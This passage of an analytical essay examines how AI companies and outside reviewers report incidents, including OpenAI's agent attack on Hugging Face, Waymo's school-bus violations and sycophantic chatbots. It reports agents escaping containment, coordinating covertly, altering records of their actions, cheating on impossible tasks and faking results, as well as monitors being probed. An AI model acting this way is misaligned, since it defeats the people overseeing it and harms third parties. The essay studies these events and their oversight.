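| OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety | Plaintiffs' lawyers and support groups | Alleged |
| ChatGPT caused or contributed to deaths | Plaintiffs | Alleged |

The New York Times also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't show how often GPT-4o harmed people, or whether these people would have become ill without it, but they help explain why it mattered to some readers of OpenAI's posts whether the model was "balanced" or only "more balanced."

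### Grok's image editing

In January 2026 xAI faced an outcry because people were using Grok to undress women in photographs and post the results on X, the social network xAI owned. On January 14 X announced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes such as bikinis. The limits also applied to paying subscribers.

Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok by giving it fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asking for sexualized or humiliating versions. In many cases they told it that the person had not consented. Reuters reported in February that Grok had complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. Rival chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same requests. xAI did not answer detailed questions and sent its standard reply, "Legacy Media Lies".

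The rate fell from 82 percent to 67 percent, but with so few requests, a difference that large would appear about one time in ten even if xAI had changed nothing. The later batch is the fairer test of the limits, since xAI may still have been introducing them when the reporters started.

Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing the flood of images that had caused the scandal. The announcement had named "the Grok account", so on a narrow reading xAI did much of what it had promised. But the reporters got their pictures privately, from the chatbot. The model could still make the images and often did, even when the reporters said that the subject objected. Like xAI's explanations of Grok's failures in 2025, the announcement was accurate about one part of the product but easy to mistake for a statement about the whole.

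### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025 NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation after a Waymo driverless taxi went around a stopped bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the regulator thought there had very likely been other such incidents.

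On November 24, an NHTSA official wrote to Waymo about 19 violations that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented, and asked whether the company had an appropriate fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo replied that on November 17 it had finished updating the software in every affected car.

Austin soon told CBS News about a twentieth incident, according to *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. On December 5 Waymo announced a voluntary recall, which for a software fault means an update. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed its recent fixes were sufficient and would not comply with Texas officials' request to stop driving near schools at busy times.

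Waymo filed the recall on December 10. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company describes the defect in the past tense. "Prior to" the update, its cars would sometimes stop for a bus and then set off again while the lights were still flashing. The filing adds that all the affected cars have the new software, which is good evidence that Waymo installed the update but not that it fixed the defect.

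The violations continued. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported that Austin had counted 24 by January 14, 2026, the latest on January 12. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a recall has worked, into 2,895 Waymo cars. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete.

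Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) could not verify that claim. It also noted that a query is not a finding and that the published file omits the total number of incidents as confidential.

The update may have made a difference even though most of the violations came after November 17. That period may have been longer or included more driving, and people were watching Waymo's cars more closely by then. Judging the update would require the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, which nobody has published.

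Austin's school district recorded 19 violations in about 14 weeks of school before its letter to Waymo, and five more in about five weeks of school from then to mid-January. That is a drop from about 1.4 a week to one a week. If the true rate had stayed the same, there would still have been about a one-in-three chance of five or fewer violations in the second period. The update may have helped a little, but it didn't stop the behavior.

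Waymo may have since solved the problem. Eight months without a citation would be encouraging, although schools are closed for part of that time and a car can illegally pass a school bus without being ticketed. A later update that worked would make children in Austin safer, but it would also mean that the fix Waymo called sufficient in December 2025 had not been enough.

### Why behavior is harder to check than an outage

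Cloudflare's software failed because a file had grown too large. Its engineers could learn a lot about whether their fix worked by running the repaired software once on another oversized file and seeing whether it crashed. Likewise, once Anthropic's engineers had found the bug that made Claude Code delete Claude's reasoning, they could confirm that the deletions had stopped.

A model's behavior varies from one run to the next. Suppose a chatbot encourages a delusion in one of every 1,000 conversations. A tester who changes nothing and runs 1,000 more has a 37 percent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing no failure, and might conclude that the problem is fixed. The tester would need about 3,000 consecutive conversations without a failure to be 95 percent sure that the rate is now below one in 1,000. Kirgis and colleagues ran 56 in total, because people had to copy the messages and grade the replies.

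People also disagree about what counts as a failure. In the same study, the two human graders' scores for particular behaviors correlated at 0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A car that passes a stopped school bus, however, has broken a clear rule, often in front of witnesses. That helped Austin contradict Waymo within weeks, while the evidence about GPT-4o took months to come out.

Testers may not be examining the product that people use. Most researchers send questions through a company's API because it is cheaper and faster than using the chat window. Kirgis and colleagues tested both, using the API versions that OpenAI offers for studying its chat models. GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API as in the chat product, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API. A researcher who used only the API would have greatly overestimated the improvement from GPT-4o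 to GPT-5.

The model can also change between tests. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behavior as good through the API on the same 14 scenarios. By early October, good behavior far outweighed bad under the same model name. OpenAI's October 3 update might explain the reversal. Anyone who had published the August result as a description of GPT-5 would have been out of date within two months and unable to rerun the old version.

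A better score can also hide a new fault. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) measured how often two Claude models changed an answer after a suggestion. When the suggestion came from a user, Sonnet 5 changed its answer 78 percent of the time and Opus 5 only 21 percent, which makes Opus 5 look far less sycophantic. But when the same suggestion came from a more credible source, Sonnet 5 changed its answer 98 percent of the time and Opus 5 only 27 percent, even though changing it was sometimes right. Some of Opus 5's apparent resistance to sycophancy may be stubbornness, which a company that tested only for sycophancy would miss when it reported a fix.

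Claims to have removed a cause are even harder to verify. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compared two versions of Meta's Llama model that differ only in their post-training. The newer one agreed with users' false statements about a tenth as often, but the internal components used for both this kind of agreement and lying had barely changed. Those components may do no harm while the behavior stays rare, but another round of training could bring the behavior back, and a company that had tested only the model's answers would have no warning.

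Unlike an outage, a sycophantic model may be something customers want back. Thousands of people asked for GPT-4o, and OpenAI restored it for six months. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. The commercial pressure behind the April release was therefore still there after the company had changed its tests. The memo doesn't prove that OpenAI trained its later models to flatter, but a sycophancy score from August 2025 can't establish that they don't.

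## What pushes a report toward reassurance or alarm

The pressure to keep users happy affects postmortems as well as models. But that pressure isn't evidence that a company slanted a particular report, and almost no outsiders have watched an AI company write one. Most of what we know about how postmortems are written comes from software outages and data breaches. The research on self-serving explanations mostly studies what executives tell shareholders about bad results.

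### Who writes the public version

According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, Cloudflare published a detailed postmortem less than 24 hours after its November 2025 outage ended. The company explained that its chief executive, Matthew Prince, had joined the call where engineers were working on the problem, and afterwards wrote the first draft himself at home. He had therefore heard the facts directly from the engineers, and presumably had the authority to publish them.

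At other companies, engineers often collect the facts while public relations, legal or marketing staff write, edit or approve the text, as Adaptive Capacity Labs observed. Without changing any facts, an editor can decide what goes in the first paragraph and which comparisons to make. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have described how it divides the work, so we can only infer that facts get lost between engineers and writers. This is plausible at OpenAI, where the leaders of the incident response hadn't heard about a message board that colleagues had seen weeks earlier.

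Companies often choose when to publish. OpenAI published a day after connecting its models to the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic published about a week after finding its first incident. A company can describe an attack within a day, but it probably can't find out that quickly what another team noticed in May.

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about learning from incidents, thinks companies generally prefer to say too little. In a passage quoted in Elezea's *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage* (2025), he points out that every detail gives critics something to use, and that people did use details from Cloudflare's own postmortem to criticize the company.

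### Lawyers and the written record

After a data breach, companies increasingly make their first call to a lawyer, who then coordinates everyone else, according to *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response Undermine Cybersecurity?* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2022). One reason is attorney-client privilege, which keeps a client's confidential communications with its lawyers out of court. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) attributes lawyers' dominant role partly to their supposed ability to keep an investigation's findings confidential.

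*Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with experts to study how lawyers and insurers affect the response to a breach. In slides presenting the study, Böhme shows the conventional response ending with a stage called "learn & improve" and the response that outside lawyers coordinate ending with "litigate".

Lawyers also influence what investigators write. The Stack quotes researchers' finding that investigators are often told to leave out "gratuitous" remarks about best practices, presumably because a plaintiff could use them to argue that the company fell short. According to FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, lawyers also said they tried to prevent risk assessments that showed glaring weaknesses, for example by marking them with red labels.

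Courts have made lawyers more cautious about written reports. Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022) reports that after a federal court ordered a company to give plaintiffs its forensic report, lawyers placed further limits on written reports and recommendations. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege*, warns that privilege is unlikely to cover a report mainly about the technical side of a breach. Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) adds that sharing a report widely can weaken the claim to privilege. But a good postmortem needs this kind of technical report, and whoever writes the public version has to see it.

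This evidence concerns private reports on cyberattacks, and companies may handle a flattering chatbot differently. But if investigators never write down a recommendation, it is less likely to appear in a public postmortem. Outsiders will also find it harder to establish what the company knew, because there may be no document for a court to obtain.

Lawyers can also make a report less reassuring. A false assurance can lead to a lawsuit, especially against a listed company, which can be liable for misleading investors. A careful lawyer may therefore delete a claim like "fully resolved" as readily as an admission like "we should have known".

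### A cause somebody can fix

Investigators are likely to find the causes they already know how to fix. Engineers who set up test environments know how to find and close an open network connection, but in July 2026 Anthropic had no comparable fix for a model that explained away evidence of harm. An investigation can therefore stop at the open connection even if no one intends to protect the model.

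Customers add to this pressure because they want to know whether the product is safe to use today. A company can answer them with "We closed the connection," but it may lose them to a competitor if it writes "we don't understand why the model did this."

### Blameless inside, anonymous outside

Blameless writing was meant to get engineers to admit mistakes to their colleagues, but it can have the opposite effect when a company publishes the postmortem.

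Suppose the invented clinic company's internal postmortem records that an operator entered a wrong setting, and that nobody caught the error because the company had dropped its requirement for a check by a second person in January. The report names no one, so the operator can speak freely. Colleagues can still look up who dropped the requirement, ask why, and argue for restoring it.

Leaving out who made a decision, a practice meant to protect junior employees from punishment, can also shield executives from scrutiny. The public version of a postmortem might say only that "a process gap allowed an incorrect setting". Outside readers can't tell whether someone forgot to include a check or an executive removed it to save money. These failures need different remedies, and an executive who removed a check may do the same thing elsewhere.

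OpenAI leaves a similar gap by not explaining why it decided to let its agents continue on June 27. Readers need to know what rules the on-call staff were following, what authority they had and what pressures they were under, but not their names.

Naming a culprit doesn't necessarily make a report more candid. When xAI's Igor Babuschkin blamed a new employee who had come from OpenAI, readers learned little about why xAI let one person change the prompt unchecked.

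### What crisis researchers expect companies to say

Benoit (1997) argues in *Image repair discourse and crisis communication* that an accusation threatens a company's image only if people believe the company was responsible and the act was offensive. The company can dispute either belief, promise to correct the problem, or apologize. Benoit divides these responses into five strategies, and all five appear in accounts of AI failures.

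| Strategy | Benoit's example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, including shifting the blame | Exxon blamed officials for delays in cleaning up the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill | Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by users for Tay's tweets |
| Evading responsibility, such as by pleading good intentions | Sears said it "would never intentionally violate the trust" of its customers | Anthropic wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models" |
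| Reducing offensiveness, such as by comparison with something worse | Sears called unneeded car repairs preventive maintenance | Anthropic listed ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's |
| Corrective action | AT&T promised to spend billions on reliability | Waymo updated its software |
| Apology, which Benoit calls mortification | AT&T apologized for an outage | Anthropic apologized for hiding limits on Fable 5 |

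These categories are so broad that a completely accurate postmortem would use several of them. Finding one in a report is therefore not evidence of bias, but a reader can see from it which claims to check.

Benoit warns that reassurance can backfire. A false denial can destroy a company's credibility, so a company at fault should probably admit it immediately. Playing down the damage is also risky. An Exxon official said the company had counted only 300 dead birds, when Alaska had retrieved tens of thousands. Exxon also blamed the ship's captain, but it had hired him and put him in command, so it still shared the responsibility. However, Benoit acknowledges that an apology may invite lawsuits, so a company may have to choose between repairing its image and avoiding litigation.

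Benoit's advice comes mainly from case studies. *Prescribing versus describing* (Dardis and Haigh, 2009) tested all five of his strategies in an experiment about a harmful product. Reducing offensiveness consistently gave consumers a better impression of the company than the other four did, including apology and corrective action, which gives communications departments a good reason to choose it. But the experiment measured reactions to a company's message, and the advantage may not last if later evidence shows much more harm than the company reported.

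Situational crisis communication theory, which draws on Benoit's list, predicts which response will best protect an organization's reputation. Its central idea is that people's reactions depend on how responsible they think the organization is. They assign it very little responsibility for rumors or product tampering, somewhat more for technical failures, and a great deal for human error or misconduct. The theory recommends denying a false rumor, offering an excuse for an accident, and apologizing or offering compensation when the organization is clearly at fault. If the organization has a bad reputation or has had similar crises before, it should respond to an accident as if it were clearly at fault.

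The theory puts protecting people from harm ahead of protecting reputation, but it also gives companies a reason not to apologize too much. In experiments, a full apology for an accident protected a company's reputation no better than an excuse combined with concern for the victims and information about the remedy. An excessive response can even make people think the crisis is worse than they had assumed.

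AI companies have sometimes blamed people more than their technology. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people forgive technical failures more easily than human ones. Amazon insisted that the cause was "user error, not AI error", and Anthropic at first blamed the way people had set up its tests more than it blamed Claude. The companies may have believed these explanations. But they also sell the technology, so admitting a fault in it could harm them more than admitting an employee's mistake.

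### Explaining a bad year

Researchers have studied self-serving explanations in companies' reports to shareholders for decades. They usually find that executives credit good results to their own decisions and blame bad ones on outside conditions such as a weak economy. *Self-Serving Attributions in Corporate Annual Reports* (Tsang, 2002) found this pattern in 208 annual reports from Singapore, replicating an earlier American study.

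Executives who blame disappointing results on outside events may be sincere rather than protecting themselves. They expected their plans to work, so they look for something that changed outside the company. Tsang's data strongly supported this kind of explanation, based on the information managers have, over one based on their motives. The same could be true of an AI company that has tested its model for months and then sees it misbehave in a new environment.

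Larger studies use software to find the excuses. *The Blame Game* (Zhou, 2014) analyzed about 70,000 transcripts of the calls in which US executives discuss quarterly results with analysts. It counted a sentence as blame if the sentence mentioned the economy or the industry and contained more negative words than positive ones. Companies with a high share of such sentences later underperformed those with a low share by up to 7 percent a year, after adjustment for risk. Executives at the high-share companies were also less likely to lose their jobs over poor returns. But the measure can't distinguish a bad excuse from an accurate description of a recession.

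In *Are performance explanations credible or strategic?*, Gong, Hao and Wang (2024) tried to separate companies' credible excuses from strategic ones. They used how closely each company's results depended on the economy and its industry to predict how much it would blame outside conditions, and called the predicted amount credible and the rest strategic. Both kinds of blame increased when results were poor, so some of the excuses were fair. But only strategic blame weakened the link between executives' pay and company performance, which suggests that executives can gain financially from unsupported excuses.

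Investors can check some of these excuses, for example by comparing a retailer that blames a weak economy with other retailers. The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2014) describes research finding that investors make such comparisons, and Gong and colleagues cite the same research as evidence that managers avoid excuses the market can easily refute. An AI company's explanation of why its model misbehaved is much less likely to be refuted this way, because outsiders rarely have the transcripts or comparable incidents elsewhere to check it against.

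### Does owning up pay?

If candor reliably benefited companies, they would have a selfish reason to resist the pressure to reassure. The best-known evidence that it does is a study by Fiona Lee, Christopher Peterson and Larissa Tiedens of letters to shareholders from 14 companies in three industries. The letters covered 1975 to 1995, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. Business Journal Daily's *Companies Benefit by Accepting Blame for Poor Performance* reports that the five companies that blamed themselves most for bad results had stock returns 14 to 19 percent higher a year later than the five that blamed others most.

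With only five companies in each group, one or two unusual ones could account for much of the gap. The study also can't show that the admissions caused the higher returns. Tiedens told CFO that executives who really believe a mistake was within their control will probably change their behavior. If so, the change in behavior may have produced the higher returns, and a company that copied only the wording would gain little.

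A larger study, *Do top management performance attribution patterns matter to subsequent organizational outcomes?* (Lehmberg and Tangpong, 2018), found no such benefit. It examined letters from 50 American and 50 Japanese companies after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008. Two coders classified each sentence with the companies' names removed. Self-blame had no significant relationship with later profitability or improvement. Companies that blamed outside causes improved less afterwards, but the effect was small. The study measured profit rather than share price, so it doesn't directly contradict the earlier one.

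Lehmberg and Tangpong also avoid calling these explanations biased, because proving bias requires knowing the true cause. For some AI failures, a later investigation identifies at least part of the true cause, which can then be compared with the original explanation.

Two further studies differ on how audiences react. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why CEOs need to show more humility when results are poor* (2023) describes an analysis of more than 35,000 earnings calls, in which analysts gave higher profit forecasts to companies whose chief executives cited internal reasons for bad results. An experiment with 307 analysts gave the same result. The analysis of the calls used a crude measure of internal reasons, counting words such as "my" and "our". *Internal Credit and External Blame* (2026), which used a language model to classify explanations of companies' operations, linked taking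 credit and blaming others to more favorable market and media responses.

The evidence therefore doesn't show that candor benefits companies, and it may not apply to AI failures. An executive who admits to a bad pricing decision rarely gives anyone grounds to sue, but an AI company that admits it ignored warnings about a chatbot may help the family of someone who died after using it to sue. Its lawyers therefore have more reason to advise silence.

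### The case for forgiving early errors

Many people would say that early reports are wrong only because they are early. A company that publishes after one day has to guess at things it will know in a month. If critics treat each correction as a sign of dishonesty, the company will wait a month next time, and victims won't be able to protect themselves in the meantime. Lawyers restricted written reports after one court ruling, which shows that companies respond to such penalties. On this view, a roughly correct first account that invites correction is more useful than a perfect one that arrives too late to help.

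This is a strong argument against punishing error, but a weaker one against punishing unsupported confidence, because AISI said it was uncertain about an agent's beliefs and still published within a week.

If haste explains the lean toward reassurance, that lean should shrink when companies take longer to write, and public agencies that report equally fast should make similar mistakes. Companies should also correct errors that make them look better as promptly as errors that hurt them unfairly. OpenAI did poorly on this last point in its July 28 update, which corrected "pre-release" but not "highly isolated environment".

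### The case that alarm sells

AI companies may want their reports to frighten people. A model that finds an unknown flaw and breaks into another company is plainly powerful, and the story reaches investors and customers who would never read a benchmark score. Alarm may also persuade governments to trust only a few large companies with such systems. If so, a dramatic confession serves as advertising, and first accounts are likely to exaggerate what the model did.

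OpenAI's first post on the Hugging Face attack partly fits the view that companies use these reports to advertise how fearsome their models are. It called the incident unprecedented and wrongly implied that the more capable model would soon reach customers. But it left out the most dramatic fact, that agents had been coordinating through a message board. Amazon denied that AI had caused its outage, and Anthropic at first portrayed Mythos 5 as reasonably confused. A company trying to advertise a fearsome model would have had little reason to play down an incident in these ways.

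A company may also have both motives at once, wanting its model to look powerful and itself to look in control. The phrase "highly isolated environment" serves both aims, because a stronger-sounding sandbox makes the model seem cleverer for escaping and OpenAI seem more careful. A fair test would therefore count revisions to claims about a model's abilities separately from revisions to claims about the company's safeguards.

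| What to compare | If companies favor reassurance | If reports are merely early | If companies favor alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First claims about safeguards with the later record | Safeguards prove weaker | Errors shrink with more time to investigate | No clear prediction |
| First claims about the model's abilities with the later record | Dangerous abilities prove greater | Errors shrink with more time to investigate | Abilities prove less impressive |
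| Company reports with equally fast reports from public agencies | Companies' reports are milder | Both make similar errors | Companies' reports are more dramatic |
| Dramatic failures with dull ones | Companies play down both | Both contain similar errors | Companies publicize the dramatic ones |

Even a clear result might not hold for every company. A startup seeking investment may gain more from a frightening story than a cloud provider would, since the provider's customers mainly want their systems to keep running.

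## Investigation by outsiders

Anyone who can read a company's internal records can check its postmortem against them. Ezell and colleagues argue that existing incident reports, which rely largely on public data, are not enough to explain what AI agents do, because investigators need details such as the user's prompts. A company usually has those details and decides who else sees them.

Suppose the invented clinic company invites an honest expert to count the patients whose notes went to the wrong clinics. The expert correctly reports 900, but readers never learn that an executive had dropped the check by a second person, because nobody asked about it. An expert who did ask might not find the answer if the company chose which messages the expert could read. An expert who found it might have to delete it if the company could redact the report.

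An outside review can be accurate and still make a failure seem less serious than it was. To judge a review, readers need to know who chose and paid the investigators, what period and questions they covered, what they could examine, and who could cut or delay the text.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI reached an agreement with METR and Redwood on July 29, eight days after it announced the attack on Hugging Face. METR sent two staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood sent its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt. METR's standard policy is to take no payment for independent assessments, but OpenAI gave the investigators free use of its models to analyze the data.

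OpenAI set the review period as June 26 to July 13, and nearly everything the investigators read dated from July 7 or later. The review therefore left out the message boards that agents had used since May and the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems on July 19. It also did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, investigation or planned fixes.

Within that period, the investigators had to answer seven questions. Six were which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI requested the seventh, which was whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehavior. The question was fair, although a company might like it because a benchmark is easier to replace than a model's disposition. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs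 are impossible to break into by the permitted route, and the investigators concluded that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

The investigators read transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't run the research model that accounted for about 95 percent of the attackers, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to request each set of data.

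For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. On the last visit, it added a set of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To test whether this larger set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From the results, they estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's activity. Outsiders can use this check whenever a company gives them two separate records of the same events, since anything missing from one record should leave unexplained traces in the other.

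OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice to fill gaps in the data, and they substantially expanded and revised their report each time. Greenblatt said their view of the agents' aims changed greatly on the last visit, which suggests that a report based only on the original two days would have been careful but wrong about the agents' motive.

The investigators also depended on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and they worried that its summaries gave an "overly charitable picture" of the agents' reasoning and deception. They did not catch it lying but could not rule out that it had. A second reading by another developer's model would have been a useful check.

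OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the review. It removed some details of how the main model was trained and used, and the investigators marked the gap in their text. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators responded by correcting it and editing its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

Those edits are harder to assess than the redaction. Readers can see from a redaction notice that something is missing, but outsiders can't tell which findings moved down the page or which adjectives became milder. There is no public evidence that OpenAI could insist on such changes, and some probably made the report more accurate. Still, research on spin in medical trials shows that wording alone can change what expert readers conclude.

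### The questions METR proposed

METR had published a proposal for investigations of this kind on July 28, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them thoroughly.

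| METR's question | Did the August review at OpenAI cover it? |
|---|---|
| Which models were involved, and under what conditions? | Yes |
| Which safeguards were active? | Only in passing |
| How did the agents' reasoning change during the incident? | Yes |
| Did the agents try to deceive people? | Yes, as part of a question about concealment |
| Did copies of the models work together? | Yes |
| Would the agents have done something worse in other circumstances? | No |
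| Did the incident belong to a wider pattern? | No |
| Did particular training runs reinforce the behavior, and did it appear suddenly? | No |
| Would the company's planned fixes remove the cause? | No |

The August review covered most of METR's questions about what happened, but none about how the behavior arose in training or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. Readers still had only OpenAI's account of the causes and remedies, the subjects on which a company has the most room to choose a flattering interpretation.

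METR had good reason to ask about a wider pattern. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had taken part in the pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risks from agents working inside AI companies. According to The Decoder, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, in some cases by faking results or hiding what they had done.

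To answer its full list of questions, METR wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved and try to reproduce the behavior. They would also need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and permission to search the training data for earlier examples. The most thorough investigation would include ablations of the training data. At OpenAI, the investigators received the transcripts and interviewed staff but could not do the rest.

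METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. The August review fits the description of a narrower first investigation, but OpenAI has not announced a second one into the questions the review left out.

### Is a limited review worth having?

Critics of the August review object that OpenAI gained the credibility of an independent investigation while it controlled what the investigators could ask, see and print. They point out that OpenAI need not invite the same people back after its next failure, so investigators who hope to return have a reason to be tactful. On this view, a narrow review can be worse than none, because people who hear that outsiders have investigated may stop asking questions.

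US Senator Blumenthal accused OpenAI in a letter of taking steps to "limit independent accountability" and asked whether the company had restricted what METR and Redwood could see (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). He also requested a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment, after Time quoted an OpenAI employee who said related incidents had "been happening for a while". The August review had excluded this question about a wider pattern. *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*, by midian182, reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI another 16 questions.

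The investigators called their work "an excellent precedent" and thought it very valuable for a company to bring in outsiders while its own investigation was still under way. Their findings support this view, because without the review the public would have had much weaker evidence that about 700 agents joined the attack, or that agents had altered records of their own actions. The investigators also published the exclusions and limits along with the findings. A month later, METR's president could give lawmakers an account of the incident from an organization other than OpenAI (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

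The August review was clearly better than nothing, but it is less clear that it set a good precedent. The next company may copy the right to redact and the list of excluded questions but leave out the two extra visits that rescued the findings.

Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies claims more than the science can yet support. Financial auditors check accounts against agreed rules for what counts as revenue or debt. AI companies don't make standardized safety claims that could be checked this way, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. An outsider's verdict therefore rests largely on judgment, and Cotra argues that readers need to see the evidence behind it.

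### Reviews at Anthropic

Anthropic offered broader terms for METR's inquiry into its four cybersecurity incidents. The inquiry was initially set for eight weeks, but Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary. METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which would let it look for a wider pattern. Anthropic employees could share confidential information with METR's investigators.

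These terms look much better than six days and seven questions, but nobody can say whether they produced a better account until METR publishes its findings. Preparing for METR had already helped in one way, by leading Anthropic to find the fourth incident.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports and criticized at least one. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. In a review dated May 8, METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the survey had too few respondents and overly coarse answer options, and that people are poor at answering such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

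METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in Anthropic's report. By May, however, METR had tested the model itself, and nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research. In a tally of revisions, Anthropic's conclusion would count as confirmed, even though Anthropic had published it without enough evidence.

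Publishing reviews the way METR published this one would also help with invisible edits. METR released both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. It explained the differences and advised readers to rely on the original. If METR and Redwood had done the same with their August draft, readers could have judged OpenAI's influence on the tone.

The terms of outside review can vary a great deal at the same company. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the section on misalignment in Anthropic's August risk report, Anthropic had the right to redact their text or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That counts in Anthropic's favor, but a veto makes it hard to learn much from published reviews, because the public might never hear of a blocked one.

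METR had far more access for its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at the company for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing.

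Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to rely on METR's account of what it shows.

Even so, METR's access to the private report revealed a difference that outsiders could not otherwise have found. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private version that METR read. Publicly, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated from the private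 figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

Anthropic had some grounds for its public sentence, since it thought the central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But it had written down its uncertainty and left it out of the public version. The more candid sentence already existed, so haste doesn't explain the omission. The difference also mattered for Anthropic's own rules. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use on July 15 was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

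### Evaluators who stay

Both companies have since moved from one-off reviews to ongoing arrangements. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require it to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, on narrower terms.

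OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for such arrangements. Outside testers used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. The attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so no test of a finished model could have caught it. Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But the facts support it, since agents began leaving notes for one another in May and OpenAI never intended to release the model that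 did most of the damage.

People with longer access can also test safeguards, which the August review at OpenAI excluded. In October METR published the results of a three-week test in which one of its employees and one of Redwood's tried to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several new weaknesses. They also learned that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began, although it had traced the first message boards to training.

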